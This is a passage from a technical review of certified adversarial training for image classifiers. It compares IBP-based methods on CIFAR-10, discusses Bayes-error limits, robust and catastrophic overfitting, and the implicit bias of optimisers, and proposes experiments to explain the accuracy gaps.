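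At the same radius, the attack loss never exceeds the IBP loss, and neither does any weighted average of the two. The set of networks with a mixed loss below some threshold therefore includes every network with an IBP loss below it, along with others. Giving up soundness in training thus lets it select networks that IBP would have penalised heavily. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this inclusion may not hold exactly for MTL-IBP, because its attack there uses a larger ball.

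However, a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust. If α is too small, training can return networks that no verifier can certify in reasonable time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports this pattern for a related loss on TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset. As α fell, natural accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy first rose and then dropped sharply.

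In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compared these methods on CNN7, tuning each carefully. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Attack accuracy is the share of test images on which the network withstands strong attacks. With ordinary training, the same architecture reaches 91.27% natural accuracy.

| Training method | Natural / certified / attack at 2/255 | Natural / certified / attack at 8/255 |
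|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 / – / 72.41 | 78.71 / – / 35.93 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 / 56.10 | 48.51 / 35.28 / 35.48 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 / 62.62 | 49.96 / 35.25 / 35.69 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 / 65.56 | 52.71 / 35.34 / 36.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 / 67.69 | 54.28 / 35.41 / 36.02 |

At 2/255, switching from IBP to MTL-IBP raised natural accuracy by 11.3 points and certified accuracy by 8.4 points. The architecture and the verifier stayed the same, so neither was what limited the IBP network's accuracy. The verifier left only about 0.1% of test images undecided for the IBP network, so its low certified accuracy comes from predictions that are wrong or not robust, rather than from robust predictions that the verifier failed to prove.

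This does not settle whether IBP training failed to optimise the IBP loss. The MTL-IBP network has loose interval bounds, so its IBP loss may well be higher than the IBP network's. In that case, even perfect optimisation of the IBP loss might not select the MTL-IBP network.

A single published result can understate the accuracy a method can reach. Mao and colleagues raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from the 52.85% reported earlier to 55.99% by correcting implementation details, tuning the regularisation and using a stronger verifier.

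At 8/255, changing the balance between attack and bounds with MTL-IBP raised accuracy on unaltered images by 5.8 points but certified accuracy by only 0.13.

### Learning from robust teachers

Two papers from 2026 improve the attack side of the mixed loss with a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a student to match the teacher's features, the activations just before the last layer. The method, CC-Dist, penalises the squared distance between the teacher's features on the original image and the student's features under perturbation. It represents the student's features under perturbation by mixing the features at an attacked input with their interval bounds, using the same weight α as in the main loss.

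Adding a teacher in CC-Dist raised average natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 79.83% to 81.59% over six runs, and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, while certified accuracy went from 34.89% to 35.05%, a change well within the variation between runs. In one comparison at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 test images for a student and 1.2% for its teacher. An ordinarily trained teacher gave worse results, so the student benefits from the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy.

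AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead trains the student to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, and adds the usual IBP loss. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin of the correct class grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the student's cat logit should exceed its dog logit by ln 8, or about 2.1. The paper suggests that this makes the objective smoother.

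AD-CERT reached 79.21% natural and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. In a comparison with CC-Dist at 2/255, using the same teacher and verifier, AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%) but lower natural accuracy (79.21% against 81.04%). Both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and according to the paper, more tuning might narrow the gap.

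Each improvement with the same architecture proves that earlier training missed better certifiable networks. A lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that the architecture is the limit, since better networks may exist that no current method finds. De Palma believes that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where SortNet, which has a different architecture, does better and certifies 40.39%. That is a reasonable conjecture, but SortNet could also do better because it is easier to train.

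### Whether the data set the limit

A rival explanation blames neither the networks nor their training. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that overlap between classes limits the certified accuracy of every classifier. If the same image could belong to two classes, even the best classifier must sometimes be wrong. The lowest possible error is the Bayes error:

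Bayes error = average over x of [1 − max over k of p(k | x)]

Here p(k | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class k. An image that is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3 contributes 0.3.

A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the same label throughout the ball around it. Zhang and Sun represent this requirement by blurring the distribution of each class over such a ball, and they prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. The Bayes error rises from 8.54% to 9.24% for a synthetic dataset of two half-moons with ε = 0.15. They then derive a limit on certified accuracy by also counting inputs too close to the boundary between classes as errors. The limit is 85.72% for the half-moons, where certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it is 67.49%, which is coincidentally also the natural accuracy of the IBP network in *CTBENCH*.

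The best certified accuracy at 2/255, about 65%, is below this limit. Accuracies under attack are above it, at 72.41% for the PGD network and 70.62% for CC-Dist. They do not refute the limit, because attacks can miss adversarial examples. If the limit is correct, the attacks on the PGD network must have missed an adversarial example for at least 4.9% of all test images.

There are stronger reasons to doubt the number. Nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun estimate it by placing a smooth bump on each training image and adding the bumps up. With only 5,000 images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the result depends heavily on the shape and width of the bumps, which can make the classes overlap. Zhang and Sun also estimate that the ordinary Bayes error is at least 3.1%, which would limit natural accuracy to 96.9%, but Hwang and colleagues cite natural accuracies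 above 99%.

The formula for the limit can also be too pessimistic, so it is not always a valid upper bound. Suppose two equally likely classes are spread evenly, one over [−10, 0] and the other over [2.5, 12.5], and ε = 1. A threshold at 1.25 classifies every input robustly, but the formula gives an error of about 0.6% because it blurs the data first and then counts blurred inputs near the boundary as errors.

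Training images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so they do not overlap at these radii. Zhang and Sun reply that the labels are still uncertain, because human annotators gave differing labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they re-examined. Their point about the images is fair, but the benchmark scores each network against one fixed label per image, and ordinary networks predict most of these labels correctly. Uncertain labels can therefore directly account for only a small part of the lost accuracy.

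Overlap also does not explain why certified training loses more natural accuracy than adversarial training. At 2/255, the PGD network has higher natural and attack accuracy than MTL-IBP on the same data. At 8/255, SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy, so the data allow a higher certified accuracy than any of the ReLU networks achieved.

A weaker guarantee would relax the limit. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers probabilistic robustness, which allows a small share of perturbations to change the prediction. The error is then at least the Bayes error for full robustness in a much smaller perturbation ball.

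### Dividing up the gap

The best natural accuracies on CNN7 divide the gap between ordinary training and IBP on CIFAR-10 into three parts. The table uses the *CTBENCH* figures, except for the best certified ReLU network, where it uses the averages for CC-Dist. The split is approximate because the training set-ups differ.

| Loss of natural accuracy, in percentage points | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
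| From ordinary to adversarial training | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| From adversarial training to CC-Dist | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| From CC-Dist to IBP | 14.1 | 6.7 |

Overlapping classes could explain at most some of the first part, the accuracy lost to robustness against attacks. CC-Dist finds more accurate networks with the same architecture without losing certified accuracy, so the third part comes from training with the IBP loss. At 2/255, this part is more than half of the gap. The second part is the largest at 8/255. There may be too few accurate networks that a verifier can certify in time, or training may fail to find them, and current evidence does not show which.

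Even for the third part, it is unclear whether IBP training is limited by the small set of networks that IBP can certify or by a failure to find the best of them. An experiment with a known solution could help. It would start from an IBP-trained network and keep only the training images that IBP certifies for it, so the architecture is known to contain a network with perfect IBP-certified accuracy on those images. A new network would then be trained on them from a random start. If IBP certifies clearly fewer of the images for the new network, the optimisation has missed a solution that exists. If it certifies all of them, the class becomes the more likely limit, though the selected images may be easier than the rest. Repeating the test at 8/255 with a network from CC-Dist, and with an exact verifier in place of IBP, would address the second part.

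The Bayes-error explanation needs a separate test, which could use the existing human annotations of CIFAR-10. If overlap between classes limits certified accuracy, failures should be concentrated on images whose labels annotators dispute, and certified accuracy should be close to 100% on images where all annotators agree.

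## Whether the searched class generalises better or worse

A network can do badly on test images because it never fitted the training images, or because it fitted them in a way that fails on new ones. The views of the effective class lead to opposite predictions about the second problem, which the generalisation gap measures. The gap should narrow if certified training in effect chooses from fewer functions than ERM, because it then has fewer ways to fit the training set by luck. It should widen if the worst-case loss makes the loss class richer, as the complexity bounds suggest.

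Both predictions can be right if they concern different gaps between training and test accuracy. One gap is in natural accuracy, the share of unaltered images the network classifies correctly. The other is in robust or certified accuracy, the share of images on which the network withstands an attack or a verifier proves the class. Neither gap determines test accuracy. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is perfectly robust and has no gap of either kind, but it is right only 10% of the time.

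*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment in which the generalisation gap was much larger under attack than on natural images. The adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost completely, even under attack. On test images, its natural accuracy was about 87%, a gap of at most 13 points, but its accuracy under attack was 47%, about 50 points lower than in training. On MNIST, the same method reached around 90% under attack, with a fairly small gap.

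### Why robustness can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues explain the large gap with a model simple enough to solve. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The standard deviation σ is a small constant times d^(1/4).

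One training example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner sets w = yx and predicts the sign of w·x for new inputs. On a new example, the signal adds θ·θ = d to the margin. The largest noise term, the dot product of two independent noise vectors, is typically about σ²√d, which is a small constant times d. The signal therefore nearly always exceeds the noise, and the error is at most 1%.

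An ℓ∞ adversary lowers this margin by ε‖w‖₁. With n examples, the learner averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ, which reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. As long as the noise still exceeds the signal, ‖w‖₁ is roughly dσ/√n, and the adversary lowers the margin by an amount of order ε d^(5/4)/√n. To keep this amount below d, the learner needs n of order ε²√d. If ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.

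Schmidt and colleagues prove that other learning methods can hardly do better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / ln d, every method has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. For a fixed ε, quadrupling the dimension therefore roughly doubles the number of examples robust learning needs, while ordinary learning still needs one.

This limit holds for any class of predictors, so a smaller class helps only if it suits the data. In the same paper's second data model, for example, every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 and again needs only one example. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and a similar rounding step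 considerably reduced the number of images needed for robustness.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove a more extreme version. For a training set of 50,000 examples, their construction uses 23 input coordinates. The first 22 are +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate equals the label times a tiny number δ. A linear classifier that reads the label from this coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an adversary can set the coordinate to zero. The learner must then know the rule, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. Averaged over all rules, every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

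Real images do not follow arbitrary rules, so the evidence that data matter in practice comes from Prach and Lampert's experiments. More training data reliably raised robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that contain only a tiny share of the variance, and networks still classified the projections well. Ordinary training can therefore use features that are too small for a robust classifier to rely on. Their 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly, so the function class did not limit these networks' test accuracy, at least for Euclidean perturbations of size 36/255.

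The extra data need not have labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust risk into the error on unaltered inputs and a term for predictions that change under perturbation. Estimating the second term requires only inputs. According to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), more data can help or hurt how well robust models generalise to unaltered inputs.

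### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy can fall during a single training run, and too little data does not explain why. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. The error also rose from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on the much larger ImageNet dataset at ε = 4/255.

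Early stopping was the most effective single remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them. For a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with the lowest error of 46.7% reached during training. Penalties on the absolute values or squares of the weights left final errors of 53.0% and 55.2%, respectively. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, did clearly better, with an error of 40.2%.

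The size of the architecture does not explain the rise in error. Wider networks had lower robust test error both at their best and at the end of training, but networks of every width overfitted. The loss class does not explain the rise either, because it depends on the architecture and the perturbations, which stay fixed throughout a run. The reached set does change during a run, because it depends on the number of passes through the data.

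Overfitting also makes networks harder to certify. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) compared adversarially trained networks with and without early stopping. The overfitted ones had lower certified robustness, especially at larger Euclidean radii.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at ε = 2/255 and more severe at larger radii. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked individual test images from the most robust point of training to the end. Images that lost their robustness were generally still classified correctly when not attacked. According to the paper, the network keeps the useful features but also memorises noise in the training images, which moves the decision boundary closer to some test images.

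The choice of attack may also contribute to robust overfitting. Standard adversarial training uses the cross-entropy both to find the worst input and to update the weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead maximises the margin by which a wrong class wins in the attack step, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting. If that result holds widely, the late rise in test error comes from a particular training procedure and isn't inherent to robustness.

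Removing the late rise would still leave a gap. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that a large enough architecture contains infinitely many networks with almost no adversarial training error and good robust accuracy on new data, provided that the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough. But they conclude that some robust generalisation gap is inevitable.

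### The price of implicit bias

When many networks fit the training set robustly, the optimiser determines which one training returns. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) works out which linear classifier the optimiser selects under the worst-case exponential loss, e^(−margin). The paper studies steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length. This is gradient descent if length is measured by the Euclidean norm, and coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, if it is measured by the ℓ1 norm.

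Suppose that some linear classifier is correct throughout the ball around every training example. In the limit of tiny steps and endless training, steepest descent for the ℓr norm approaches the direction of the solution to

minimise ‖w‖ᵣ subject to yᵢ w·x′ ≥ 1 for every i and every x′ in the ball around xᵢ

The training loss goes to zero for every choice of norm, so it doesn't show when the norm is a poor match for the perturbations.

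For example, let the true label be the sign of the first coordinate, and let ε = 0.2 for ℓ∞ perturbations. The training set consists of (1, 0.8) with label +1 and its mirror image (−1, −0.8) with label −1. Coordinate descent approaches the direction w = (1, 0), and gradient descent approaches w = (0.8, 0.6). Both classify every point in the two training balls correctly. The test input (1, −0.9) has label +1. Its margin under (1, 0) is 1, which the adversary can lower only to 0.8. Under (0.8, 0.6) the margin is 0.8 − 0.54 = 0.26, and the adversary can subtract 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, so the second classifier is correct on the unaltered input but not robust there.

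The ℓ1 norm suits ℓ∞ perturbations in this example, but it is not always the best choice. If the true rule depends on many coordinates and each input has few nonzero coordinates, the Euclidean norm gives better bounds. The choice of norm makes no difference at the largest ε for which a robust linear classifier exists, because all the norms then select the same solution.

In simulations where both the rule and the inputs involved many coordinates, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without an adversary. With an adversary and few training examples, their robust generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points. Tsilivis and colleagues got a similar benefit from gradient descent by writing each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v², which steers it towards a small ℓ1 norm without changing the predictor class. Two parametrisations of the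 same class can therefore have very different reached sets.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart at ε = 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient, both reached 100% robust training accuracy. On test images, sign descent was 4.11 points better on average and showed no robust overfitting. Gradient descent did better on convolutional networks, so neither optimiser is better for all networks.

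For linear classifiers, the certified loss equals the worst-case loss, so the theorem applies unchanged to certified training. No such theorem covers IBP training of deep networks, but the MNIST result is a reason to doubt that equal training accuracy indicates equal robustness.

### Overfitting in certified training

While building *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found that certified training with settings from the literature often produced strongly overfitted networks. They added L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and searched for a strength at which training and validation performance roughly matched.

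The benefit for IBP was small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, and a penalty five times as strong lowered it to 54.11%. On TinyImageNet, the gain was about 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lightest penalty tested reduced certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%, and every certified method did best without a penalty. Adversarial training needed a penalty 20 times as strong as IBP's at 2/255, and still needed one at 8/255. One would expect this pattern if large interval boxes already restrict the network heavily.

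The final gap is also a poor test of the class, because the researchers tuned until the two performances matched. The reported accuracies seem to come from the same validation images used for tuning. If the researchers chose among 100 networks using 10,000 images, the allowance of 0.015 in the Hoeffding bound for a single network would grow to about 0.021. That is too small to affect the comparison with ordinary training, but it exceeds the differences in certified accuracy between the leading methods at 8/255.

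Different certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier could not certify 5,206 of the 10,000 images for any of six training methods. If the failures had been independent, 766 would have been expected. Most failures are therefore not specific to one method, although the networks were all trained on the same images and could have learned the same misleading patterns.

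Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) give clearer evidence of certified overfitting in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. They trained SortNet and other Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 images mixed with images from a generative model that was itself trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The table shows SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255, in per cent. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a standard way to reduce overfitting. The columns with generated images show the best of three results, each obtained with a different number of generated images.

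| SortNet | Real images, 3,000 epochs | Real images, 6,000 epochs | With generated images, 3,000 epochs | With generated images, 6,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 39.72 | 39.05 | 41.32 | 40.70 |
| Without dropout | 37.44 | 36.50 | 41.71 | 41.78 |

On real images alone, doubling the number of epochs (passes through the data) lowered certified accuracy, and so did removing dropout. With generated images added, the network without dropout performed best. The same class could therefore produce better certified networks once the training set was harder to memorise. In this case, at least four points of the lost certified accuracy were due to the data rather than the class.

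### Underfitting and overfitting at once

A certified network can fit natural data poorly and still overfit its certified objective, because natural and certified accuracy require different margins. The network classifies an image correctly if the margin is positive, but the verifier certifies it only if the margin exceeds the amount the bound subtracts. Suppose this amount is 0.2 for every image. If training raises the margins of many training images to 0.25 while similar test images have margins of 0.1, the network classifies both groups correctly, but the verifier certifies only the training images. The penalty on sensitivity may also prevent the network from learning the fine distinctions that other training images require, so natural accuracy stays low even on the training set.

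SortNet both underfits and overfits. According to Altstidl and colleagues, removing dropout increased the gap between its training and test natural accuracy from 4.16 to 12.89 points. Its natural test accuracy was about 56%, so it classified fewer than 70% of its training images correctly, whereas an ordinary network can fit nearly all of them. Yet its certified accuracy on new images fell with longer training. Low natural accuracy therefore does not prove that the effective class is too small to overfit.

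### When a weak attack replaces the worst case

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure that affects adversarial training with single-step attacks such as FGSM, which moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The network stays robust to FGSM, but its accuracy under multi-step PGD, a stronger attack, suddenly drops to almost zero. Despite the name, the gap is between accuracy under two attacks, not between accuracy on training and test images.

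De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether interval bounds can prevent this failure. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training of a deep residual network collapsed about halfway through 30 epochs at 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding an IBP term to the loss prevented both collapses, because the IBP loss is sound and so penalises the weakness that FGSM misses.

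ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less compute, also worked. It multiplies the absolute weight matrices together to get the width the IBP box would have if every ReLU passed its input on, then adds a multiple of this width to the attack loss. But interval terms can also cause collapse. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training with N-FGSM, a noisier version of FGSM, collapsed at ε = 12/255 only when the MTL-IBP loss was added.

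De Palma and colleagues then tuned certified training for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. The table gives average test accuracy (%) for CNN7 after 160 epochs under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Exp-IBP is a weighted geometric mean of the attack loss and the IBP loss.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
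|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

Although IBP uses no attack in training, it had the highest accuracy of these methods on CIFAR-10 at the two larger radii. Its lead at 16/255 is within the variation between runs. It was far behind at 8/255, and on CIFAR-100 both interval methods had lower accuracy than PGD. The strong regularisation of interval training can therefore help on new images when perturbations are large and there are few classes. These are test accuracies only, so they do not show whether IBP fits the worst case better in training or generalises better from it.

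### Corrupted images

Generalisation can also mean accuracy on images unlike those in the training set. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and added stripes, that were absent from training. They divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its natural accuracy, and report that certified training improved this ratio over ordinary training for every corruption except brightness. They also write that the effect of certified training ranges from a great improvement to a significant deterioration, depending on the corruption, which seems inconsistent with the first result.

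Certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, and worse on images with stripes. Changing the training radius from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference in most cases, and the ranking by certified accuracy did not predict the ranking on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, certified networks did better than ordinary ones on local changes such as noise and pixelation, but worse on changes to the brightness or contrast of the whole image. This makes sense because a global change can move an image far outside the ball that training covers.

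A network can have a higher ratio of corrupted to natural accuracy than another and still classify fewer corrupted images correctly. Suppose that a network trained with IBP at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 kept 90% of its natural accuracy of about 49% under some corruption, while an ordinarily trained network kept only 70% of its 91%. The ordinary network would still classify 64% of the corrupted images correctly, and the IBP network 44%. The ratios are evidence of stability under corruption, but a user who needs correct answers may still prefer the ordinary network.

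### Whether any measure predicts the gaps

None of the complexity measures proposed for the effective class has been shown to predict these generalisation gaps for certified training. Norm-based bounds are far too large to be informative. Tightness varies with certified accuracy at small radii, but certified accuracy is not a generalisation gap. In adversarial training, wider networks overfit but still reach lower robust test error, which is the opposite of what width would predict as a complexity measure.

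Some theories analyse the training procedure instead of the class. Stability bounds, for example, limit how much the result of training can change when one training example changes. *PRBench* (2025) highlights a stability bound for worst-case losses, which are less smooth than ordinary ones. The bound has an extra term proportional to η, a measure of this lack of smoothness, and the paper that derived the bound links this term to robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations based on stability, training dynamics and expressive power. Explaining why a gap arises is still weaker than predicting its size for a given network.

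The best predictor so far is the difference between a certified network's training and test accuracy, which Altstidl and colleagues found predicts how much generated images will improve its certified accuracy. This is useful in practice, but it requires test data and doesn't show which property of the class caused the difference.

To test this directly, researchers would train several hundred networks with IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, varying the radius, width, regularisation, number of epochs and size of the training set. They would run the same verifier, with the same time limit, on samples of training and test images to measure each network's certified gap. They would then compute each candidate measure from the weights and training images alone, and check whether it ranks the gaps correctly among networks with similar certified training accuracy. Without this restriction, a measure could rank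 the gaps correctly merely because it reflects how well each network fitted the training set. The measure should also predict the gaps for a training method and a dataset that were not used to choose it.

Training on random labels would test more directly whether certified training shrinks the class. Researchers could shuffle the labels of the training images and record how many images each method can still fit and certify as ε grows. If IBP certifies few of the shuffled labels where ERM fits nearly all of them, the set of functions IBP reaches is less able to fit noise, which would support the first prediction. If IBP certifies many, the accuracy it loses on real labels would need another explanation.
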